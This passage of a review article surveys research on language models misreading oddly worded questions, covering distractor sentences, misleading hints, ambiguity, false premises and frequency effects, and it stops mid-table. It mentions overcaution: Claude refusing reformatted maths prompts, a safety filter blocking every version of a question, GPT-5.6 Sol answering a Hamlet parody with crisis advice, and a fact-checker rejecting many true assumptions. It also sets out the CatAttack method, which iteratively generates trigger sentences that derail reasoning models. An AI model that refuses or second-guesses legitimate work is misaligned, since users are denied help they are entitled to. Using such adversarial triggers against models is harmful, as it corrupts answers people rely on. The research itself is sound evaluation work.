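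These figures also describe a worst case. Wu and colleagues tried candidate questions on a pool of strong models, rewrote those that the models answered too easily, and kept versions that caused failures. They say the benchmark does not estimate how often such errors happen in everyday use. The ranking may not be entirely fair, because the pool included four of the models they later tested, and Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote and judged the questions.

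Models also did worse on questions containing more numbers. The extra numbers may have distracted them, but the questions also differed in other ways. A stronger test would use the same question and vary only how many numbers it contains.

### Is it misreading or missing common sense?

One explanation for the car wash error is that models lack common sense. The question never states that the car must be at the car wash, so models can't be misreading that fact. They have to infer it, as people do. In the July tests, Li and colleagues added a clause stating the missing condition, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry. All ten models then chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout rose from 80% to 97%. The models could use the condition when it was stated, but some had failed to infer it.

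The other explanation is misreading, meaning that a model knows the fact but answers a different question. A reply in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* compares how long it takes to start the car and find parking with how long it takes to walk. That comparison is sensible for someone making a short trip, so the model seems to have started from the wrong problem.

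There is direct evidence that some models have the knowledge needed to answer the carwash question. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, describes a run in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a prompt that made the model spell out the task before answering raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0% to 85%.

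Wu and colleagues also argue that models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. They took replies in which four models had noticed a problem but carried on, and asked again. When they revealed the problem or asked about the fact without the surrounding task, each model responded correctly in more than 90% of cases. But because the models had already noticed something wrong in these replies, the experiment provides little evidence about replies that never mentioned the problem, where the knowledge might be missing.

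For the car wash question, the second explanation has more support. The goal lowered the score for walking in all seven models that Li and colleagues measured, which would be hard to explain if the models had not learned that the goal matters. A model can have learned that a car wash needs a car and still give that fact too little weight. It is less clear whether the same holds for SaliTrap's stranger requests.

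### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

An irrelevant sentence doesn't change the answer to a problem, but it can make a model get the answer wrong. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints an example from a 2023 experiment by Shi and colleagues. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24. A model solved this problem but failed when it included an extra sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. A 2024 survey, also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, notes that irrelevant sentences distracted GPT-3.5 and a related model more when the sentences shared words with the problem.

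Later tests showed even larger effects. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates, adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). The GSM-Symbolic researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

All these sentences sound as if they might belong to the problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models when added to any maths problem. They named their method CatAttack after one of the sentences it found, "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."

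Testing added text on a reasoning model would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without a reasoning mode. They started with 1,618 problems that it had solved. GPT-4o added text to a problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the new version, and a third model checked the answer. If the answer was still right, GPT-4o revised the addition, for up to 20 rounds. This produced wrong answers on 574 of the problems.

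About 20% of the successful versions also misled DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Human checks found that only 60% of these kept the meaning of the original problem. From the valid cases, the researchers chose three sentences that did not depend on a particular problem. These were the fact about cats, advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

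In one example, the task is to find the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin tosses when the first two are heads. At least 8 of the other 10 tosses must be heads, which happens in 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of 1,024 equally likely cases, so the probability is 7/128. With the cat sentence added, the model answered 7/32.

### How much did CatAttack raise errors?

Error rates roughly tripled when the sentences were added. On 225 new problems, DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. But the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer, so each problem had three chances to fail.

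That alone could account for much of the increase. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on each attempt and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in three attempts at the original problem is 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4%. The same calculation gives about 8.2% for the smaller model. Both are close to the reported results. In practice, errors would cluster on the harder problems, making these figures somewhat lower.

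The results for single sentences are therefore more informative. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the question about 175 doubled it. The cat sentence left R1's rate unchanged and raised the smaller model's by only 24%. Rajeev and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. R1 made so few errors without the added sentences that doubling its rate means only three or four more mistakes in 225 problems.

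The most effective added sentence was also the most relevant to the problem, since "around 175" suggests an answer. In the printed example for it, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's. Jim therefore weighs a quarter as much as Bob, and Bob weighs 160 pounds. The example shows the model's answer changing from 171.43 to 160, so either the added sentence corrected a mistake or the two answers are in the wrong order.

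The added sentences also made some answers much longer. The table gives the percentage of answers that exceeded 1.5, 2 and 4 times their original length.

| Length of reply | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 times the original | 28.0 | 42.2 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| Over 2 times | 16.2 | 32.5 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Over 4 times | 4.8 | 15.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

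Longer answers cost more and take more time, even when correct. But answer length also varies between runs of the same prompt, so the sentences did not cause all of these increases.

Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports larger effects in a wider set of models that included DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4, with the odds of a wrong answer rising by as much as 700%. That is the highest figure for any model, and even a small increase can be a large percentage when the original error rate is very low.

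### Do newer models still get distracted?

Newer models seem to cope well with a harmless extra detail. In their July 2026 test, Li and colleagues added irrelevant clauses, such as one about a couch's light grey fabric cover. Across the ten models, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.1. These changes are much smaller than the large drops in older tests, although this test used everyday choices rather than maths problems.

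*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text formatting of competition maths problems in 13 ways and found that most leading models were largely unaffected. Claude was an exception because it refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Because the benchmark changed only formatting, these results are only indirect evidence about irrelevant sentences.

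An added sentence that contradicts the problem does more harm than an irrelevant one. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break* (2026) reports that such contradictions largely determined which competition problems counted as fragile for reasoning models. Problems that were fragile for one model also tended to be fragile for others. In all 20 comparisons of two open models on the same problem, either both models coped with the changes or both failed.

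### True statements that answer a different question

An added sentence can also be true and closely related to the question without answering it, which makes it harder to ignore than a fact about cats. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in English and Farsi. One question is which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the added hint describes his second marriage, to a German student, and Germany is one of the options.

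A misleading hint lowered the nine models' average accuracy on the English questions from 48.27% to 22.77%. The share of answers matching the hint rose from 22.70% to 67.13%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell the least, from 57.40% to 43.99%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 53.00% to 17.03%. The Farsi results were similar, although GPT-4o's Farsi scores without hints are identical to its English scores with hints, which looks like a copying error.

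It was reasonable for models to rely on the hints in this test. The prompt introduced each hint with "Here is a piece of information" and allowed only an option number as the answer, so the models couldn't question the hint in their answers. The models also got more than half of the questions wrong without any hint. Someone who doesn't know whom Jamalzadeh married might reasonably guess Germany after reading about a German wife.

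In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without help, to rule out ignorance as the cause of errors. They then added a true statement about a different person, place or date. For instance, a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 might come with the rate for 1 January 2016. In 29.3% of cases across six open-weight models, the model gave the wrong answer that the statement supported.

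One model, OLMo-2-13B, accounted for much of that average. It switched to the wrong answer 72.8% of the time, while the other five averaged 20.6%. Some of the original correct answers were also probably lucky guesses. In a smaller check, Wang and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. The switching rate fell to about 18%, or 9.5% without OLMo.

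Adding the correct fact alongside the misleading one almost removed the effect, reducing the rate from 29.2% to 0.9%. False statements misled the models much more often, in 75.4% of cases on their own and in 21.0% when the correct fact was also present.

When asked separately whether a true but irrelevant statement applied to the question, the models correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time, even though every statement specified the date, place or subject it was about. Even when a model identified the mismatch, it chose the misleading answer on 20.3% of those questions. All six models were fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

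## Ambiguous wording and false assumptions

Some questions have more than one meaning or contain a false assumption, and a good answer has to point this out. Typos and rhymes don't need the same treatment when, for example, the question is how much twelve pens cost, because the price can be worked out without mentioning them.

A question is ambiguous when it has more than one reasonable reading and the context doesn't make clear which one is meant. Suppose A warns B that a lot of backstory is coming, and B replies, "Drop the lore man." B could be telling A to share the backstory or to leave it out. An explanation of the reply should mention both readings.

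A false presupposition is an untrue assumption built into a question. One exam-style question quotes the speech in which Othello calls Desdemona "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions. Othello has no suspicions at that point in the play, and "wretch" was a term of affection. A good answer corrects the assumption instead of finding jealousy in the speech.

A question can also quote an altered version of a familiar text. One example is a passage by the philosopher Immanuel Kant with the word "genome" inserted, though the word was coined more than a century after his death. As with an altered riddle, the reader has to check the wording against memory.

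### The LALA benchmark

All three examples come from *The LALA Benchmark*, an October 2026 test of how well models analyse language and literature. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote its 236 open questions, with an ideal answer to each. Seventeen models answered the questions, and six of the experts marked the answers 0, 1 or 2 for coverage of the ideal answer, accuracy and relevance. A model's score is its average mark as a percentage of the maximum.

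The researchers then ran the test again with reworded questions. A small model, Qwen3 14B, reworded 222 of the questions in up to ten ways each, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3 14B marked the 36,227 answers. The table gives percentage scores on those 222 questions.

| Model | Original questions, human markers | Reworded questions, GPT-5.6 Sol as marker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 52.9 |
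| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.1 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 Base | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The two runs agreed on which model was better in 132 of 136 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself second, while the human markers had ranked it third, so it may be biased toward its own answers.

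Qwen3 14B was a less reliable grader. One question describes a man in a bright shirt who gives a friend a gardener's phone number. The friend asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. One model's answer invented a vinyl record with a song about a gardener. Qwen3 14B gave this answer full marks, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it none.

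The 17 models' average human-marked scores were 45.3% for logic, 39.2% for linguistics and 36.9% for the interpretation of texts. Among the 27 narrower categories, the average was lowest, at 25.4%, for a group of 20 questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording, including the Kant passage. Every model scored zero on four of these questions, while the average on another was 88%.

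Models also did badly on the other two examples, which belong to different categories. They averaged 29.4% on the Othello question and 11.8% on "Drop the lore man". On the latter, DeepSeek R1 answered that B did not want to hear the backstory at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro took B to mean "Go ahead and tell me everything", and mentioned the other reading only to dismiss it. Gemini's answer is more defensible than the low average suggests, because in online slang "drop the lore" usually invites someone to tell the story.

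The most striking failure was on a version of Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten as a chatbot's reply. Models had to explain how the new style changed the speech and made it a parody. When GPT-5.6 Sol answered the question, it took the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice. The human markers gave all 17 answers zero. In the second run, GPT-5.6 Sol was a marker and gave zero to 168 of 170 answers and partial credit to the other two. Qwen3 14B gave the same 170 answers an average of 28.5%, so the extent of the failure depends partly on who did the marking.

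### Difficult questions or damaging wording?

The 25.4% average covers 17 models, including two base models that could hardly answer anything. If both scored zero on those 20 questions, the other 15 models averaged 28.8% (25.4 × 17 / 15), so the base models explain only a small part of the low score.

Weaker post-trained models lower the average more. The markers also gave a separate score for each skill a question required. The three leading commercial models earned full credit on 52.5% of the scores for textual interpretation and 73.3% of those for logic. The other post-trained models did so on 27.4% and 47.1%, respectively. The leading models also scored lower on textual interpretation than on logic, but they did much better than the average suggests.

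*The LALA Benchmark* shows that these questions are difficult for models, but not whether, or by how much, the odd wording lowered their scores, because it has no plainly worded versions of the questions for comparison. A plain version of the Othello question might ask, "Is Othello already jealous when he makes this speech?" If a model got that right but still explained the non-existent jealousy when given the original question, the false assumption would be the likely cause. If it got both wrong, it probably didn't know the play well enough.

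The second run does not supply the missing ordinary versions of the questions, because its rewordings were meant to keep whatever made each question odd. Some rewordings also changed the task by accident. One version of the Kant question added a request to explain his idea of a natural purpose, which draws attention away from the altered word. The second run also replaced the human markers with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average fell from 88% to 2% on one question and rose from zero to 47% on another. Because these changes are so large, the result for any single question is weak evidence.

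The marking also depended on what one expert thought an answer should contain. On the questions with misleading premises and altered wording, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers at 85.1% for relevance and 44.8% for accuracy, but only 22.4% for coverage of the ideal answer. Some of the omissions were surely serious, such as failing to notice a false premise. But about 50 of the 236 ideal answers were only examples of a correct answer. In the first run, only one person marked each reply, and that person could see the model's name. No outside group of people took the test, so nobody knows what a well-read human would score.

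Some scores of zero came from missing answers rather than misread questions. Claude Fable 5 returned no answer to the Kant question, and in the second run a safety filter blocked its answers to every version of it.

### Does post-training add skills one at a time?

Post-training raised DeepSeek V3's score from 2.7% to 40.5% and Ministral 3 14B's from 2.5% to 34.9%. The researchers conclude that post-training adds linguistic skills piecemeal, without producing a general ability to interpret language. They cite the uneven scores across categories and the fact that larger open-weight models did not reliably do better.

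The base models' low scores are poor evidence about what those models had learned, because base models are not trained to answer questions. These two also had a shorter length limit, and Ministral's left 22 questions blank. But blanks were not the main cause of the low scores, since both base models scored only 2.9% on the questions that every model had answered. A fairer test would first show the base model several questions with good answers, or compare the probabilities it gives to a good and a bad interpretation. *The LALA Benchmark* cites a 2023 finding by Hu and Levy that models could recognise grammatical distinctions more reliably than they could answer questions about them.

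Both the commercial models and the open-weight post-trained models did best on logic, then linguistics, then texts. These uneven scores fit the piecemeal explanation, but they fit the simpler explanation of a single general ability equally well if the questions about texts were harder or needed more background knowledge. The evidence for piecemeal learning would be stronger if a model gained one skill during post-training while related skills did not change. Checking this would require testing the same model at several points in its training, which this study did not do.

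### Answering without asking

A user who sends an ambiguous question usually has one meaning in mind, so an assistant can ask which one. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested how often ten models asked for clarification, using 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

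Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to label each question as ambiguous or not. When given only the questions, they almost always answered instead of asking for clarification. Claude models asked most often, in up to about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The labelling results support this only in part, because some models also labelled more than 60% of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that does this will label many ambiguous questions correctly even if it can't tell them from clear ones. The models tested were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 among the newest. Later models seem good at finding ambiguity when asked to. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making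 under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), four models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.83 and 0.96 out of 1 at identifying ambiguities the researchers had defined in advance.

Newer models still tend to answer before asking what the user means. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models talk to a simulated user who had one meaning in mind, answered relevant questions and corrected wrong guesses. With no special instructions, only 30.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations about AmbigQA questions were free of wrong assumptions and of repeated or irrelevant questions. The table shows how instructions changed GPT-5.4's results. The middle three columns are averages per conversation.

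| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Length in turns | Conversations with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| Ask whenever the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| Detailed advice on when and what to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask questions prevented most wrong assumptions but made the conversations long and repetitive. Detailed advice worked better, although Dutta and colleagues had refined it partly on conversations from the same benchmark.

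The rate of about 31% without instructions looks worse than it is. The researchers turned 1,142 ambiguous questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each possible meaning. A model that always answered at once with one valid reading would match the user's meaning in 1,142 of them, or 31%, which is about the observed rate. But real users don't choose every meaning equally often. If nine out of ten people who ask about *Annie* mean the same film, guessing that film is usually quicker. A short answer that identifies the film would also let the tenth person notice the mistake.

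### The same claim, assumed more and more firmly

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested false presuppositions and, unlike LALA, included plainly worded versions of its questions for comparison. It put each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests that assumed the claim more and more firmly. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, and its judgements matched human ones well on a sample of about 400.

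The table gives the percentage of correct replies for two models in reasoning mode. A correct reply rejects a false claim or agrees with a true one.

| Form of the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, false claims | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true claims | GPT-5 Mini, false claims | GPT-5 Mini, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this true? | 84.0 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 68.6 |
| I've heard this. Tell me more. | 79.2 | 84.0 | 71.1 | 76.9 |
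| This is widely accepted. What is the evidence? | 76.4 | 86.1 | 66.7 | 78.2 |
| Help me write an article confirming this. | 70.3 | 88.9 | 61.4 | 71.8 |
| Write a report confirming this. | 58.8 | 91.4 | 63.3 | 75.0 |

The first three rows are the fairest comparison because the last two ask for one-sided writing. A model that writes a one-sided report may be complying with the user's request rather than misunderstanding it. From the first row to the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7.6 points on false claims and GPT-5 Mini lost 12.5. Both models improved on true claims, so the firmer wording made them more likely to agree whether or not the claim was true.

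Missing knowledge probably causes more of the errors than wording does. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16% of the false claims when the question was neutral and about 24% when the request presented them as widely accepted. Many of the claims came from a game that rewarded people for writing claims that were hard to judge.

Reasoning mode helped only a little. It raised overall accuracy by 2–11 points across the models tested, but reasoning models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, averaged over all five forms of request. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop between the first and third rows was 8.3 points with reasoning off, hardly more than with it on. Reasoning made a larger difference when the request demanded a report. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rejected 58.8% of false claims with reasoning and 45.3% without it.

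### Objecting too often

A model can also catch more false assumptions by rejecting more assumptions overall. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026), methods that caught more false assumptions usually rejected more true ones as well. The weak point was fact-checking, since models tended to reject any assumption they could not confirm.

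Even a fairly good fact-checker would object too often in ordinary use. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions from short factual questions, with access to web search, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones but also 23.7% of the true ones. On assumptions about cancer, it rejected 69% of the true ones. The researchers found false assumptions in about 13% of 100 real user questions. At that rate, if 1,000 questions each contained one assumption, the model would rightly object to about 122 questions and wrongly object to about 206. With so few false assumptions, just asking the model to answer gave the best results overall. But the 13% is a rough estimate from a small sample, and checking would be more useful in a field where users are often mistaken.

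A test made up entirely of bad questions cannot detect this fault, because a model that called every question nonsense would score 100%. One such test, BullshitBench v2, has 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and GPT-4o-mini 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, reports a narrower range for Anthropic's models on the company's own test of false premises, from 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview.

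Accepting an unsupported assumption is sometimes right. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented details to school maths problems. In one problem, Jones had 14 items to sell, but no price was given. When the question included the detail that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that there was no financial information. When the added detail was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model answered $42 without comment.

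Four small and mid-sized models made such objections 8 to 30 points less often when the detail was usable, like the price, than when it was useless, like the birthplace. Madiraju acknowledges that this is not necessarily a mistake, because people normally accept what the other person stipulates. If a user says the items cost $3 each, $42 is the helpful answer, but if the task is to report only what a document contains, the model should say that the document gives no price.

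## Why unusual wording leads to wrong answers

When a model answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, it is tempting to say that it misread the second version. The argument runs like this:

1. The two wordings ask the same thing.
2. The model answers one of them correctly.
3. It therefore has the ability to answer the question.
4. Its failure on the other wording is therefore a failure of reading.

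Suppose a model correctly answers £8 when asked plainly what twelve pens cost, but answers £24 when the question is written as a couplet. This one pair of answers is weak evidence that the model misread the couplet, although misreading is a natural explanation. The couplet may require more reasoning, or the model may have guessed or memorised the £8. Even a model that can do the sum may read the couplet correctly and make a mistake later.

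### Wordings that take more work

Two questions can have the same answer even if one is harder to work out. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models puzzles about lines of 4 to 1,024 people. Each puzzle described neighbours in sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", listed in shuffled order, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. A second version reversed some of the sentences, so "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy".

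The order of the line stays the same, but the solver now has to relate "behind" to the "in front of" in the question. Shuffling the sentences again changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Turning every sentence round as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2.

At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 99.9% of the original puzzles with an average of 2,052 reasoning tokens, and 99.4% of the reworded ones with an average of 3,455. It read both versions correctly but needed more reasoning to solve the reworded puzzles. A model with less room to reason might fail on the reworded puzzles even if it read them correctly.

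### Luck and memory

These puzzles have yes-or-no answers, so a random guess is right half the time. GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the original puzzles right and 72.0% of the reworded ones. Rewording turned 278 right answers wrong and 314 wrong answers right, so the 278 may not all be misreadings. The table compares GPT-5-mini with an imaginary model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, which would also score 70%. Its figures are percentages of all pairs of original and reworded puzzles.

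| Result on the two versions | GPT-5-mini | Imaginary guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 54.6 | 55 |
| Wrong on both | 12.6 | 15 |
| Right on one only | 32.9 | 30 |

Guessing could therefore account for nearly all of the inconsistency. GPT-5-mini may have solved most of the short lines and guessed on many of the long ones.

A fixed habit can also produce right answers. When Jiang and Zhai used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original puzzles, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. A model that usually answers "yes" gets most of the "yes" puzzles right whether or not it has worked out the order.

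Reliance on memory is harder to rule out as a cause of wrong answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, and it correctly answered 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations are equally hard, but GPT-4 may have memorized examples of the first because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

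GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did the first sum much better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. The mention may have helped them apply a general method they had learned, or find the right pair among many memorised pairs of temperatures. To make memorised pairs less useful, the researchers used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions in a sample of web text. They still could not rule out memorisation, because they had no access to the models' training data. Altered riddles give clearer evidence of memorisation, since better recall of a riddle went with more errors on its altered version.

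### Ability without success

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence (underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the difference with two students. One passes a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, and the other knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers usually recognize that a language model can pass a test without the ability being tested, but overlook that a model can have the ability and still fail.

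*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. A base model may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

Even a model with the ability to answer a question can fail for reasons other than misreading it. Jiang and Zhai point out that a right answer to one wording and a wrong answer to another do not show whether the reading or the reasoning failed. The failure can also start earlier, when software splits the text into tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* discusses the well-known failure to count the letters in "strawberry". If the software splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model never receives the single letters, so the failure is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. This explanation has limits, though, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each spelled more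 than 99% of words correctly when McCoy and colleagues tested them on 1,000 words that each formed a single token.

An experiment would give good evidence that a model misread a question if the model repeatedly solved new problems in plain wording, the reworded versions took no extra work to solve, and the model's written working started from the wrong problem. The experiment that retold competition problems as stories came fairly close, because the researchers also asked the models to state the problem behind each story.

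### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

One proposed cause is that models respond to the grammatical pattern of a sentence instead of its meaning. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If the answer to most questions with that pattern in the training text is a country, a model could learn to answer with a country whenever the pattern appears.

To look for this habit, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, used five versions of each prompt.

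| Version | Example | Grammatical pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Same | Same |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Same | Same |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Same | Broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Same | Broken |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Different | Same |

A model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The word "Paris" alone might have produced that answer, whatever the pattern around it. To test this, the researchers also put facts into patterns that belonged to a different subject. This should make no difference if the model relied only on the name.

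They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or an artistic genre, had its own pattern. In one sentence about a place and its country, X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y, and the model had to supply Y. The table gives the share of correct answers for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

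| Version | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms when the pattern was familiar, but it lost more than half of its correct answers when the pattern came from the wrong subject. The smaller models' scores fell similarly, from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51. But all three models scored only 0.13 to 0.27 on nonsense prompts, so the "France" example is not typical.

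The artificial training data limits how far these results apply to ordinary questions. Shaib and colleagues wrote neutral sentences so that the words would not reveal the subject. A "fundamental association", for example, could be with a country, a founder or a genre, so the form of the sentence was the main sign of which fact to give. Relying on the form made sense during training, but when it pointed to the wrong subject, little else in the sentence pointed to the right one. The experiment shows that models readily learn such patterns, but not that a pattern overrides the meaning of a clearly worded question.

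The researchers also tested models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a public training collection. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. When the task was to label tweets as positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on the synonym versions of familiar patterns and 0.48 on those of unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. A drop was to be expected, because a prompt that has just failed will probably fail again with a synonym in it, whatever the reason for the first failure.

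Even with familiar patterns, OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 on antonyms and 0.15 on nonsense, so its answers clearly depended on the words too. The researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o had been trained on these tasks, and they tested no reasoning models.

### Common and rare text

A second explanation is based on how often a model has seen something in training. Base models learn to predict the next word of internet text, and McCoy and colleagues expected this to affect even tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and, to a lesser degree, when the question is.

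Their argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. For a given question, the probability of an answer is proportional to a product:

*P*(answer | question) ∝ *P*(question | answer) × *P*(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. In a task with one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But a model's estimates are not that exact. Suppose it gives the right answer a fit of 0.9 and a wrong answer a fit of 0.1, and the wrong answer is 20 times as common as the right one. The products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the right answer and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer scores higher. The researchers claim only that training should make a model behave in a similar way, not that it carries out this calculation.

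Researchers tested GPT-4 on ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of two.

The likelihood of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences in the cipher and 11% of unlikely ones. In three other tasks, the likelihood of the input had no significant effect on GPT-4. Recall of facts was an exception, as GPT-4 knew the birthdays of 99% of the public figures in the most frequently mentioned group but 23% of those in the least mentioned.

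This limits what frequency can explain about rewording. In a same-answer test about pens, the answer is £8 in every version, so the answer's rarity can't explain why a model gets some versions right and others wrong. Of the two frequency effects, only the weaker one, the rarity of the question's wording, could explain the difference. In an altered riddle, the usual answer is wrong but very common, so the stronger effect, the frequency of the answer, makes the model more likely to give it.

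McCoy and colleagues also tested wording directly by asking GPT-4 to multiply two three-digit numbers. It answered correctly 46% of the time when the numbers were written in digits, 39% in lower-case words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Only the last result differed significantly from the others. Alternating capitals are rare, but they also break words into unusual tokens, so rarity is not the only possible cause of the lower accuracy.

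In the experiment with the temperature formula, they also added the sentence "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input" as a control. It contains no new information, yet it significantly raised the accuracy of both models. This result is hard to explain by frequency or by any other simple account.

### The same problem in common and rare words

*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) compared common and rare wordings of the same questions. For each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten paraphrases with simple, common words and ten with complex, uncommon ones. The researchers scored every paraphrase by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies and kept the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring one. They used a pair only if three annotators were sure that both versions meant the same as the original, which left 738 pairs.

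| Model | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
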